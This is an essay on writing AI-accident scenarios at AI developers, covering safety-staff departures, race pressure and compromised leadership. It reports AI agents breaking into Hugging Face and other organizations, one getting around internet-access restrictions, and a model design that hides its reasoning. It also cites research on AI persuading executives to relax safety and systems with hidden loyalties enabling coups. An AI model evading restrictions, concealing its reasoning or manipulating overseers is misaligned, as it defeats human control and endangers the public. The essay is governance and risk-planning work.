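The engineer in that passage has a head of testing to call. Suppose instead that the head of testing resigned in August and the company is still interviewing candidates to replace her. The filter still misses two of the five answers, but nobody asks for a hold, so no executive has to lift one, and a log of overrides would show nothing wrong.

If the head of safety resigns in a scenario, the writer has to establish what the company can no longer do as a result. Companies survive most resignations, so the resignation alone doesn't explain why an accident becomes more likely.

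### What leaves with the person

The plainest loss is capacity. Testing a frontier model takes skilled people many weeks, and a smaller team either takes longer or does less.

Some things are known to only one or two people. An evaluator may remember that last year's alarming score came from a bug in the test, or why the team insisted that a filter block 99% of requests rather than 95%. A successor who doesn't know this history can run the same test and misread the result.

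The company may also lose someone entitled to object. If only the head of testing can place a hold, nobody can do so after she leaves unless the rules name a deputy. An acting head may formally have the same power but hesitate to use it against executives she hardly knows.

Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer, the executive who is supposed to challenge a bank's risk-taking, for much of 2022. Interest rates rose quickly that year, and the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds lost value. It failed in March 2023. In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed directors and managers for failing to manage the bank's risks, and it also criticized its own supervisors. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk in earlier years, so the vacancy didn't create the danger, but it left nobody of that rank to press for a change while one might still have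 helped. A scenario can use a departure in the same way, by giving the danger some other cause and leaving vacant the post of the person who should have objected to it.

Finally, outsiders lose a reason to trust the company. Regulators and customers can't watch the company's safety tests, so they rely partly on the reputations of the people who run them. After a well-known evaluator publicly quits, outsiders may doubt the next safety report even if the work behind it is sound.

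### Twelve evaluators, then seven

Suppose a new model needs 72 person-weeks of testing, which twelve evaluators can finish in six weeks. If five of them leave before testing starts and the launch date stays the same, the remaining seven can do 7 × 6 = 42 person-weeks, or 58% of the work. Finishing all of it would take them about 10.3 weeks, so the launch would have to slip by more than four weeks.

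Borrowed staff add less capacity than the same number of experienced evaluators would. If five researchers from other teams work at half speed while they learn, and each takes up one day a week of an experienced evaluator's time, they add 15 person-weeks and use up 6. The total rises to 51 person-weeks, or 71%. The writer should then specify which tests the team drops, because the tests it completes could catch nearly all the danger or very little of it.

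These sums treat evaluators as interchangeable, which they often aren't. Suppose 12 of the 72 person-weeks go to testing whether the model can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and only two people know how to run that test. If those two leave, the other ten have 60 person-weeks, exactly enough for everything else. A manager who looks only at the totals sees 83% of the work finished on time. But none of the pathogen test gets done, and delaying the launch wouldn't help because nobody left knows how to run it. If five of the other ten had left instead, the pathogen test could have run in full.

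Losing key safety staff can do as much damage as having an executive who ignores test results. Suppose full testing catches 90 of every 100 dangerous models, and 18 of those 90 are caught only by the pathogen test. If the only people who can run that test leave, 28 in 100 get through instead of 10. A company that ran every test but ignored one in five alarming results would also let 28 through.

Two such exits in one year are plausible, partly because one may make the other more likely. If each specialist has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year and they decide independently, the chance that both leave is about 2%. But they probably work closely together and may share a grievance or a recruiter. If one departure raises the other person's chance of leaving to 50%, the chance of losing both rises to 7.5%.

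### Departures from 2024 to 2026

A single departure matters most when the person had rare knowledge or a formal power. Each departure in a chain makes the next more likely, because those who stay inherit the work and lose allies. When a company dissolves a team, every member may stay, but raising that team's concerns is no longer anyone's job. A dismissal can also frighten the people who remain, even if the company didn't intend it to.

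In May 2024 OpenAI had the first three of these at once. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Later that week Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*). OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), about 16 were left by August. He said those who left hadn't coordinated and were "individually giving up". His count is one critic's estimate, so a scenario writer should label it as a claim.

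Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that two researchers resigned publicly within a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research, wrote that the world was "in peril" and suggested that it was hard to ensure the organization's principles guided its actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would reward the company for influencing users in ways nobody understands. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News' request for comment. Sharma's exit could directly weaken work on a safeguard, while Hitzig's fits a scenario better as an early sign of commercial pressure.

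*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI also broke up its Mission Alignment team that month and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist. Achiam left in July, and the exit of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, became public four days after his, by Gizmodo's count. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, who left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year. Bakalar was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, so her resignation may have left the company without one.

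Heidecke left after a reorganization. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced Heidecke. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thanked Heidecke and defended the merger.

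Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, rather than on safety. In a post reproduced by La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic lost no testing capacity when he left, but public attention to AI risk surged, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

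David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October, had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major releases. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Business Today's *Not nearly careful enough*, he wrote that AI companies were not being careful enough and that the problem went deeper than specific rules or laws. He wanted safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation. A successor could publish the next report on time without knowing which doubts earlier reports had left unresolved.

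### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety and alignment researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports the company's statement that they had broken its policies and its trust. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

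The investigation began after a news story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni had been urging companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He says he raised this with a board member and a senior executive, and had permission to discuss it with an outside researcher. OpenAI's investigators later suspected that researcher of the leak, but the researcher denies being the source. Balesni and Korbak say the company cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, an app it had not approved. OpenAI says this wasn't the only reason. Wang says the company told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, access she had asked it to remove.

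A scenario doesn't have to settle whether the dismissals were justified. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but the effect is plausible either way, because the remaining staff can't see the evidence either. Three weeks before the dismissals, he had posted that he was glad to be allowed to criticize OpenAI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that he had also been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organizations, during the Hugging Face investigation. Outside evaluators who lose their contact may not know whom to ask for missing data.

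OpenAI has reason to worry about secrecy. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested a man for allegedly bugging the company's meetings. It also describes a similar dispute in April 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak and he replied that the document was harmless. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would protect secrets and make it easier to tell a security dismissal from a reprisal, even if a company tried to disguise the reprisal.

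### Is this just ordinary turnover?

People often leave fast-growing companies. While OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, it lost many executives who had nothing to do with safety. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, left because of a chronic illness. Sachin Katti, the head of computing infrastructure, left to start something new, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026). Some safety staff simply change employers. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that several former OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic, where their skills may still do some good. Tom's Guide concedes that it would be unfair to infer a shared disagreement from the exits alone.

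Staff who leave can also return. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that Aleksander Madry, who once led OpenAI's Preparedness team, left in May 2026 and announced in October that he was returning to the company to work on safety. He had already moved to other work in mid-2024, so a writer would be wrong to treat his exit in May as the loss of a serving safety chief.

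The objection is a good reason not to infer motives from a list of names, but it barely affects the capacity calculation, because a team loses the same capacity whether an evaluator leaves for better pay or in protest. Motives matter more for whether colleagues follow and whether outsiders lose trust. The number of departures can also be too large for ordinary turnover. At 15% a year, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, whereas OpenAI's group lost 14 by Kokotajlo's count.

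Low turnover does not show that all is well either. Shaya Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team at Anthropic, says few people leave the company. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how his reservations hardened after he quit and began talking to outsiders. Staff may stay because they are content, or because they mostly hear the company's own arguments.

A public resignation may improve safety. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to staff objections and resignations because they fear losing the talent they need. Within days of Coxon's post, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development, though METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had already caused alarm. But a person can resign only once, and afterwards no longer sees the test results. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave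 in 2023, the threat worked partly because they were still there.

### Putting safety staff inside research teams

OpenAI presents its July merger as an improvement. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen says that faster training and shorter release cycles have made safety work harder to coordinate, and that he wants safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This is a serious argument, because evaluators who join at the end can only ask for a delay. If they have already worked with the researchers for months, they can suggest a different training method while it is still easy to change.

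Integration makes the evaluator less independent, since the evaluator now answers to someone whose job includes making the model more capable. In the earlier formula, integration may raise *d*, the share of dangerous models that testing reveals, but also *r*, the chance that the company releases one anyway. Suppose a separate team catches 80% of dangerous models and the company ignores 5% of its alarms, so that 24% of dangerous models are released. An integrated team that catches 90% does better only if the company ignores fewer than about 16% of its alarms.

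OpenAI's record so far is mildly encouraging. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after the merger because its own researchers had raised concerns. In July it still had a separate head of Preparedness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A developer could put most evaluators in research teams and keep a few outside them, with their own reporting line and the power to place a hold.

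### Facts that make a departure matter

The writer can start with the person's job and then work through what happens the next morning.

| Fact to specify | The departure changes little | The departure matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Five colleagues can run her tests | She and a friend who leaves with her are the only two who can |
| Date | A month after a launch | Two weeks into a six-week test |
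| Launch date | Moves with the testing | Stays fixed |
| Power to object | A named deputy can place a hold at once | Nobody is sure who can place one |
| Handover | Written notes that a colleague has already used | A folder of test code with no explanation |
| Colleagues | They stay and keep raising concerns | Two more leave, and the rest go quiet |
| Outside evaluators | They have several contacts | She was the only one |

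One entry in the right-hand column may be enough if no other safeguard covers the gap. Staff can leave for ordinary reasons, which makes the scenario easier to believe and helps workshop participants avoid arguing about anyone's character.

A developer can check several of these facts without waiting for a resignation. It could apply the banks' leave rule, sending both pathogen specialists away for the same two weeks and asking someone else to run their test from the notes.

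## Writing commercial race pressure

Race pressure can last for months, whereas a resignation or an override happens on a particular day. It changes many decisions that are each too small for anyone to fight over. If a scenario writer blames an accident on "competition" without showing which decisions changed, the company can't tell what to fix.

Suppose eight evaluators have 20 working days to test a new model. After five days, a rival announces a launch. The company moves its own launch forward, so testing will end on day 10, and the product team borrows two evaluators for launch preparation. Testing now gets 70 person-days in total instead of 160, or 44%, although the testing period has only halved. On day eight, a test gives an odd result that would take a week to check. The old schedule had time for that, but now the head of testing would have to ask for the launch to be delayed over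 something that is probably a fault in the test. Without anyone overruling her, she decides not to ask.

### Inputs that someone can check

The writer should tie the pressure to facts that two people would record in the same way. Four are usually enough:

- *The rival's release date*, and whether the rival announced it, someone leaked it or an executive guessed it. Leaders respond to the date they believe, so a false rumour can do as much damage as a real launch.
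- *Days left for testing*, counted from when the testers get the final version of the model. The writer should also note how many days the company originally planned.
- *A funding round or stock listing*, with its date and what the company has told investors to expect by then.
- *Revenue tied to the launch*, such as a contract that a customer can cancel if the model isn't available by the end of the quarter.

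These inputs let a writer set a level of pressure and defend the choice, but they don't determine what the company will do. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and a listing can even encourage caution, since a public disaster would hurt the share price. The numbers below are invented, and a developer should replace them with figures from its own past launches.

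| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's release | None expected for three months | Expected within six weeks | Next week, or already out |
| Money | Nothing depends on the launch date | A funding round opens this quarter | A listing or large contract depends on launching this month |
| Testing time | 20 working days | 12 working days | 5 working days |
| Staffing | All evaluators stay on testing | A quarter of them help with the launch | Half of them help with the launch, and nobody replaces those who leave |
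| Willingness to hold | An alarming result leads to a hold until someone explains it | Testers must first repeat the result | Testers must prove the danger before the launch date |

The level of pressure affects both *d* and *r* in the earlier formula, (1 − *d*) + *d* × *r*. Suppose that at low pressure the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and the company ignores 5% of alarming results. It then releases 14.5% of dangerous models unfixed. Suppose that at high pressure the tests catch 60% and the company ignores 40% of alarming results. The figure rises to 64%. Restoring only the 90% catch rate would lower it to 46%, and restoring only the 5% ignore rate would lower it to 43%. A company that protects its testing time but still lets the launch date decide what counts as proof would therefore undo less than half of the increase.

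### Why teams that want safety still cut it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to show how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can end up taking large risks. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

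A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A small *μ* means the teams are close in capability, so cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. Both start at complete safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.01. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team gains overall, so it makes the cut. The other team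 reasons the same way, and both keep cutting. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At *s* = 0.5, the gain from another small cut equals the loss, so both teams stop, with a 50% chance of disaster.

This stopping point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The general result for this case is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

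| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

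Surprisingly, knowing more about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to compensate. When everyone knows everything, the leading team always wins, but its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the level of enmity. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a team that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. A scenario writer should therefore specify what the leaders think they know about the rival. If leaked test scores show a close race, a developer could shorten testing before the rival has launched anything. This finding concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it gives developers no reason to hide their safety results. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements.

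For a company, *e* is high when losing the race threatens its survival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists an existential race for market share among the forces that distort AI developers' research spending. Trout wants governments to require insurance against catastrophes, and he works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

Armstrong and colleagues note that the model assumes all teams have the same enmity, that knowledge of capability is either perfect or absent, and that teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to one another over time. It also treats each team as a single person, so nobody inside a team can object or be overruled. It has one race with one winner, whereas real developers launch new AI models every few months and can withdraw some of them. These simplifications make the model's percentages useless as forecasts. The model is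 still useful for writing scenarios because it shows how a company can become dangerous without any change in what its leaders value.

### What developers have written about their rivals

Some developers say in their safety frameworks how they might respond to a less careful competitor. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with comparably dangerous capabilities but weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

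Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR, has a looser clause on security against model theft. The company can treat its security as adequate if it matches the security applied to other models with similar capabilities.

The argument for such clauses is sensible. If an attacker can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, a strict filter on a second model prevents little harm. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If a rival blocks 60% of dangerous requests, a company that blocks 99% could drop to 61% and still have the stronger filter. Under OpenAI's rule, the company would also have to argue that the overall risk hadn't grown. A writer can build a scenario around who makes that judgement, and on what evidence, a few days before launch.

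Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised to pause training until the necessary security was ready.

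Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a distinction between what the company will do regardless of others and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that overall risk depends on every developer, and that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

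The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a model in two situations. Both concern highly capable models, which the policy defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
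| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A close race against one careless rival fits neither of the first two rows, so Anthropic has not committed to delaying in the situation where race pressure is probably strongest. It does have a procedural safeguard. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, instead of only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. A scenario set at Anthropic could test whether executives would describe their argument in a way that triggers this rule.

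thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders see the change as a broken promise and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. The July version of the policy kept the appendix on competitors.

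The insider is probably right about what the old text allowed, but that doesn't help much with writing a scenario. A commitment that a company may drop when its rivals don't match it gives the least protection when the company most wants to keep going. A writer can assume that a company keeps a promise to pause when competitive pressure is low, but needs a further reason to assume so when pressure is high, such as a law or contract that enforces the promise.

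### What 272 experts were asked

A writer who wants a probability for race pressure may look for one in a survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, conducted between September and November 2025.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In the other, organizations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

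The experts saw a definition of each risk. Competitive dynamics meant a race in which developers or "state-like actors" rush out AI systems to get ahead of one another, and so become more likely to release unsafe or unreliable ones. Governance failure meant "inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms that fail to keep pace with AI development".

On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. Their estimate fell to 7% when they assumed pragmatic efforts, one of the largest drops for any risk. For governance failure, the business-as-usual estimate was about 14%.

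Neither figure can go directly into a company's estimate. The first covers races between countries as well as companies, and it is a probability of catastrophe, which is weak evidence of how often a company cuts its testing. The second is mainly about regulation and doesn't measure how often a board or a safety team fails. The two also overlap, so a writer shouldn't add them together. Saeri and colleagues caution that their experts are not proven forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company.

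The drop from 16.6% to 7% is more interesting than either number alone because it suggests that the experts don't consider the race unstoppable. This evidence is weak because each expert could have imagined different efforts, and a higher initial risk has more room to fall.

### The pauses of 2026 and what came before them

Developers' actions in 2026 provide some better evidence that they can resist race pressure. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and there were signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, Anthropic said in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted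 external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic took on only that step alone, and it's the one that needn't slow a company down. That choice is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning in February. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

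Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

So the leading developers can stop, even with rivals close behind. But each of these training pauses followed an incident, and Amodei's essay appeared about two weeks after METR's alarming report on the Hugging Face attack. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra followed internal test results, but it also came after a summer of incidents, and the same results might not have stopped a launch in the spring.

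For a scenario, this order of events matters more than the number of pauses. A writer can lower the pressure for some weeks after a public incident, when executives can easily justify a hold and rivals may be pausing too, but shouldn't count on a pause before the first incident. The lack of an earlier pause is a serious problem if the first visible incident is the catastrophe. A break-in at another company shows up within days and leaves time to react, but an attacker could spend months growing a pathogen before anybody outside knew that a model had helped.

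A developer can recover from a two-week pause more easily than a three-month one, particularly if its main rival has also stopped. It is harder to keep to a pause that still has two months left when a competitor launches. A workshop can present this scenario twice, set first three weeks after a widely reported incident and then a year after it, and ask each executive to write down privately the longest pause they would accept. If the answers fall from three months to two weeks, most of the company's restraint depends on recent headlines, and it should set a minimum length for pauses while people still remember the incident.

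## Writing compromised leadership, and getting it past the leaders

A minimum length for pauses only works if the executives who set it keep to it. Most of the fixes described so far have the same weakness because they end with someone telling the chief executive, or with a board that relies on what the chief executive tells it. Compromised leaders may conceal a danger for personal or company gain, give in to coercion by an investor or a government, use the company's AI systems to gain power for themselves, or act in good faith on false information.

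### Four forms, and the checks that bypass the leader

| Form | Decision rights the leader misuses | What colleagues would see | Checks that don't run through the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Deciding what the board and regulators learn; choosing who investigates | Board papers that leave out a result the testers reported | Directors who meet testers alone; outside evaluators who report straight to the board |
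| Coercion | Lifting a hold; giving someone access to a model | A sudden change of mind with no new test result | A second person who must agree; directors who can ask what changed |
| Hidden aim | Granting access to the strongest models; changing the rules they follow; assigning computing power | A small group with exclusive access, and projects that nobody will explain | Access records that the leader can't edit; outside audits of the models |
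| Corrupted information | Any of these, in good faith | Confidence about a fact that nobody else can trace | Original test results sent to directors; a second source unconnected to the first |

Leaders can conceal problems without being schemers. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, notes in *AS 2401* that managers may tell themselves a false figure in the accounts is temporary and that they will correct it when results improve. Similarly, an AI executive could tell the board on Monday that testing is complete because it should be finished by Friday. If the tests need another week when Friday comes, correcting the record means admitting that Monday's statement was false. The disputed allegations about candour at OpenAI in 2023 are a reason to write this kind of concealment into a scenario, but they are a poor template for it because workshop participants would end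 up arguing about Sam Altman.

A coerced leader may know that a release is dangerous and hope that someone stops it. Suppose an investor threatens to withhold $5 billion unless the company lifts its hold on a release. If the chief executive can lift the hold alone, the threat may well work. If two independent directors must also agree, the chief executive can truthfully say that three people must decide, and the investor has to threaten all of them. When a government makes the threat, the writer also has to consider which outside bodies could still help. A regulator that answers to the minister making the threat would not be much help, though a court might be.

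When a leader has a hidden aim, the AI may work perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats harmful human use and organizational failure as separate paths to catastrophe, and observes that harmful use may begin with a system working exactly as intended. Testers who look for disobedience will therefore miss the problem when the model is obeying the wrong person.

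In the fourth form, the leader is honest but misled by AI. Suppose a chief executive relies on the company's own AI for summaries of test results and news about competitors. One summary contains a false report that a rival will launch next week, so she cuts testing from 20 days to eight. Questioning her won't expose the error, because she believes the report. If the directors' papers come from the same AI, they may miss the error too. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) includes a scenario in which an AI persuades a pressured chief executive to relax safety standards. The eight researchers surveyed for the paper disagreed about which of its five scenarios was riskiest.

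For any of the four forms, a writer should count how many checks would still work if the leader were the problem. Suppose news of a failed test can reach the board by five routes, each of which works seven times in ten. If the routes fail independently, all five fail about one time in 400. If four of them run through a chief executive who wants to hide the result, only the fifth can still work, and the board misses the news three times in ten.

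### What auditors presume about every company

Company auditors have a similar problem. A finance director, like the manager in the hidden-trading example, can get around controls that would stop a clerk, so auditors presume in every audit that there is a risk of management overriding the controls.

The international auditing standard on fraud is *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. According to the full text, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the level of risk that managers will override controls varies between companies, but the risk is "present in all entities". Auditors must treat it as a risk to the accounts as a whole, whatever they think of the managers, and can't rebut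 the presumption that it exists. They must also presume a risk of fraud in how companies record revenue, but they can rebut that presumption in limited circumstances if they document why.

The American rules are similar. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, auditors should always identify management override of controls as a fraud risk. The audit team also has to discuss how managers could commit and conceal fraud, and should set aside any belief that the managers are honest.

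Three procedures follow, which PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* lists as specific responses to management override. Each has a plausible equivalent at an AI developer.

- *Journal entries.* Auditors test individual entries in the accounts, especially those made at the end of a reporting period. They look for entries with little explanation, or by people who don't normally make them. A reviewer at a developer could examine every change to test thresholds, hold notices and launch checklists in the two weeks before a release. ISA 240 requires evidence that the auditor has seen all the entries, so the reviewer should take the list of changes from the servers and not from the product team.
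- *Estimates.* Auditors compare management's past estimates with what happened, to see whether the errors lean one way. A reviewer could do this with executives' forecasts of when safeguards would be ready. If ten forecasts were wrong and nine of them were too early, chance alone would produce so many early ones only about 1% of the time. Ordinary optimism could explain it too, so the reviewer has found a bias but hasn't shown that anyone lied.
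- *Unusual transactions.* Auditors ask about the business purpose of significant transactions outside the company's normal business. A reviewer could ask why one investor has a version of the model without its usual safeguards, or why a large block of computing power is going to a project with no written purpose.

Auditors also have to vary their procedures unpredictably, because people who know the routine are better able to hide fraud. They can't rely on questioning managers, which may reveal fraud by employees but is unlikely to reveal fraud by management, according to the text published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants. The text suggests also asking in-house lawyers, ethics officers and staff at different levels. When auditors find evidence of fraud by senior managers, the PCAOB wants them to report it directly to the board's audit committee.

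AI developers could adopt an equivalent presumption, requiring every set of scenarios to include at least one in which the most senior leaders misuse their authority, whatever anyone thinks of the current leaders. A board committee would then have someone independent carry out the three checks before each major release. The committee should repeat the assessment when the leaders' incentives change, for example if their bonuses start to depend on a launch. CAQ (2024), a US body that represents audit firms, likewise describes auditors' fraud assessment as an iterative process that continues throughout the audit.

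The comparison is limited because accounts have to balance, which helps auditors notice missing entries, and few developers keep safety records that can be checked so strictly. Auditors may also fail to act on the presumption. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2022 statement, *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, reports that inspections consistently find weak scepticism and inadequate responses to fraud risks, including auditors who only asked questions when they should also have tested records. Bramwell's *PCAOB Puts Spotlight on Journal Entries in Latest ‘Audit Focus’* reports that the PCAOB's staff still find many deficiencies in the testing of journal entries. A developer that adopts the presumption but only interviews its executives will probably learn very little.

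### The argument about concentrated authority

The research organization Forethought makes a detailed case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for taking a hidden aim to gain power seriously, although this is the easiest of the four forms to dismiss as fiction. The paper covers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategic planning and cyber offence. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. That limit on a dictator's power would disappear if AI systems that obeyed one person replaced them. The paper describes two further dangers: systems with a hidden loyalty to one person, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. It lists the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

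If AI systems did most of a company's work, a staff threat to resign like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 would be much less effective. Staff would also find it harder to use such a threat to stop a chief executive from releasing something dangerous.

Authority can also become concentrated before anyone plans to abuse it. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers. Some engineers want it to have extra ethical constraints, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The resulting system will follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal.

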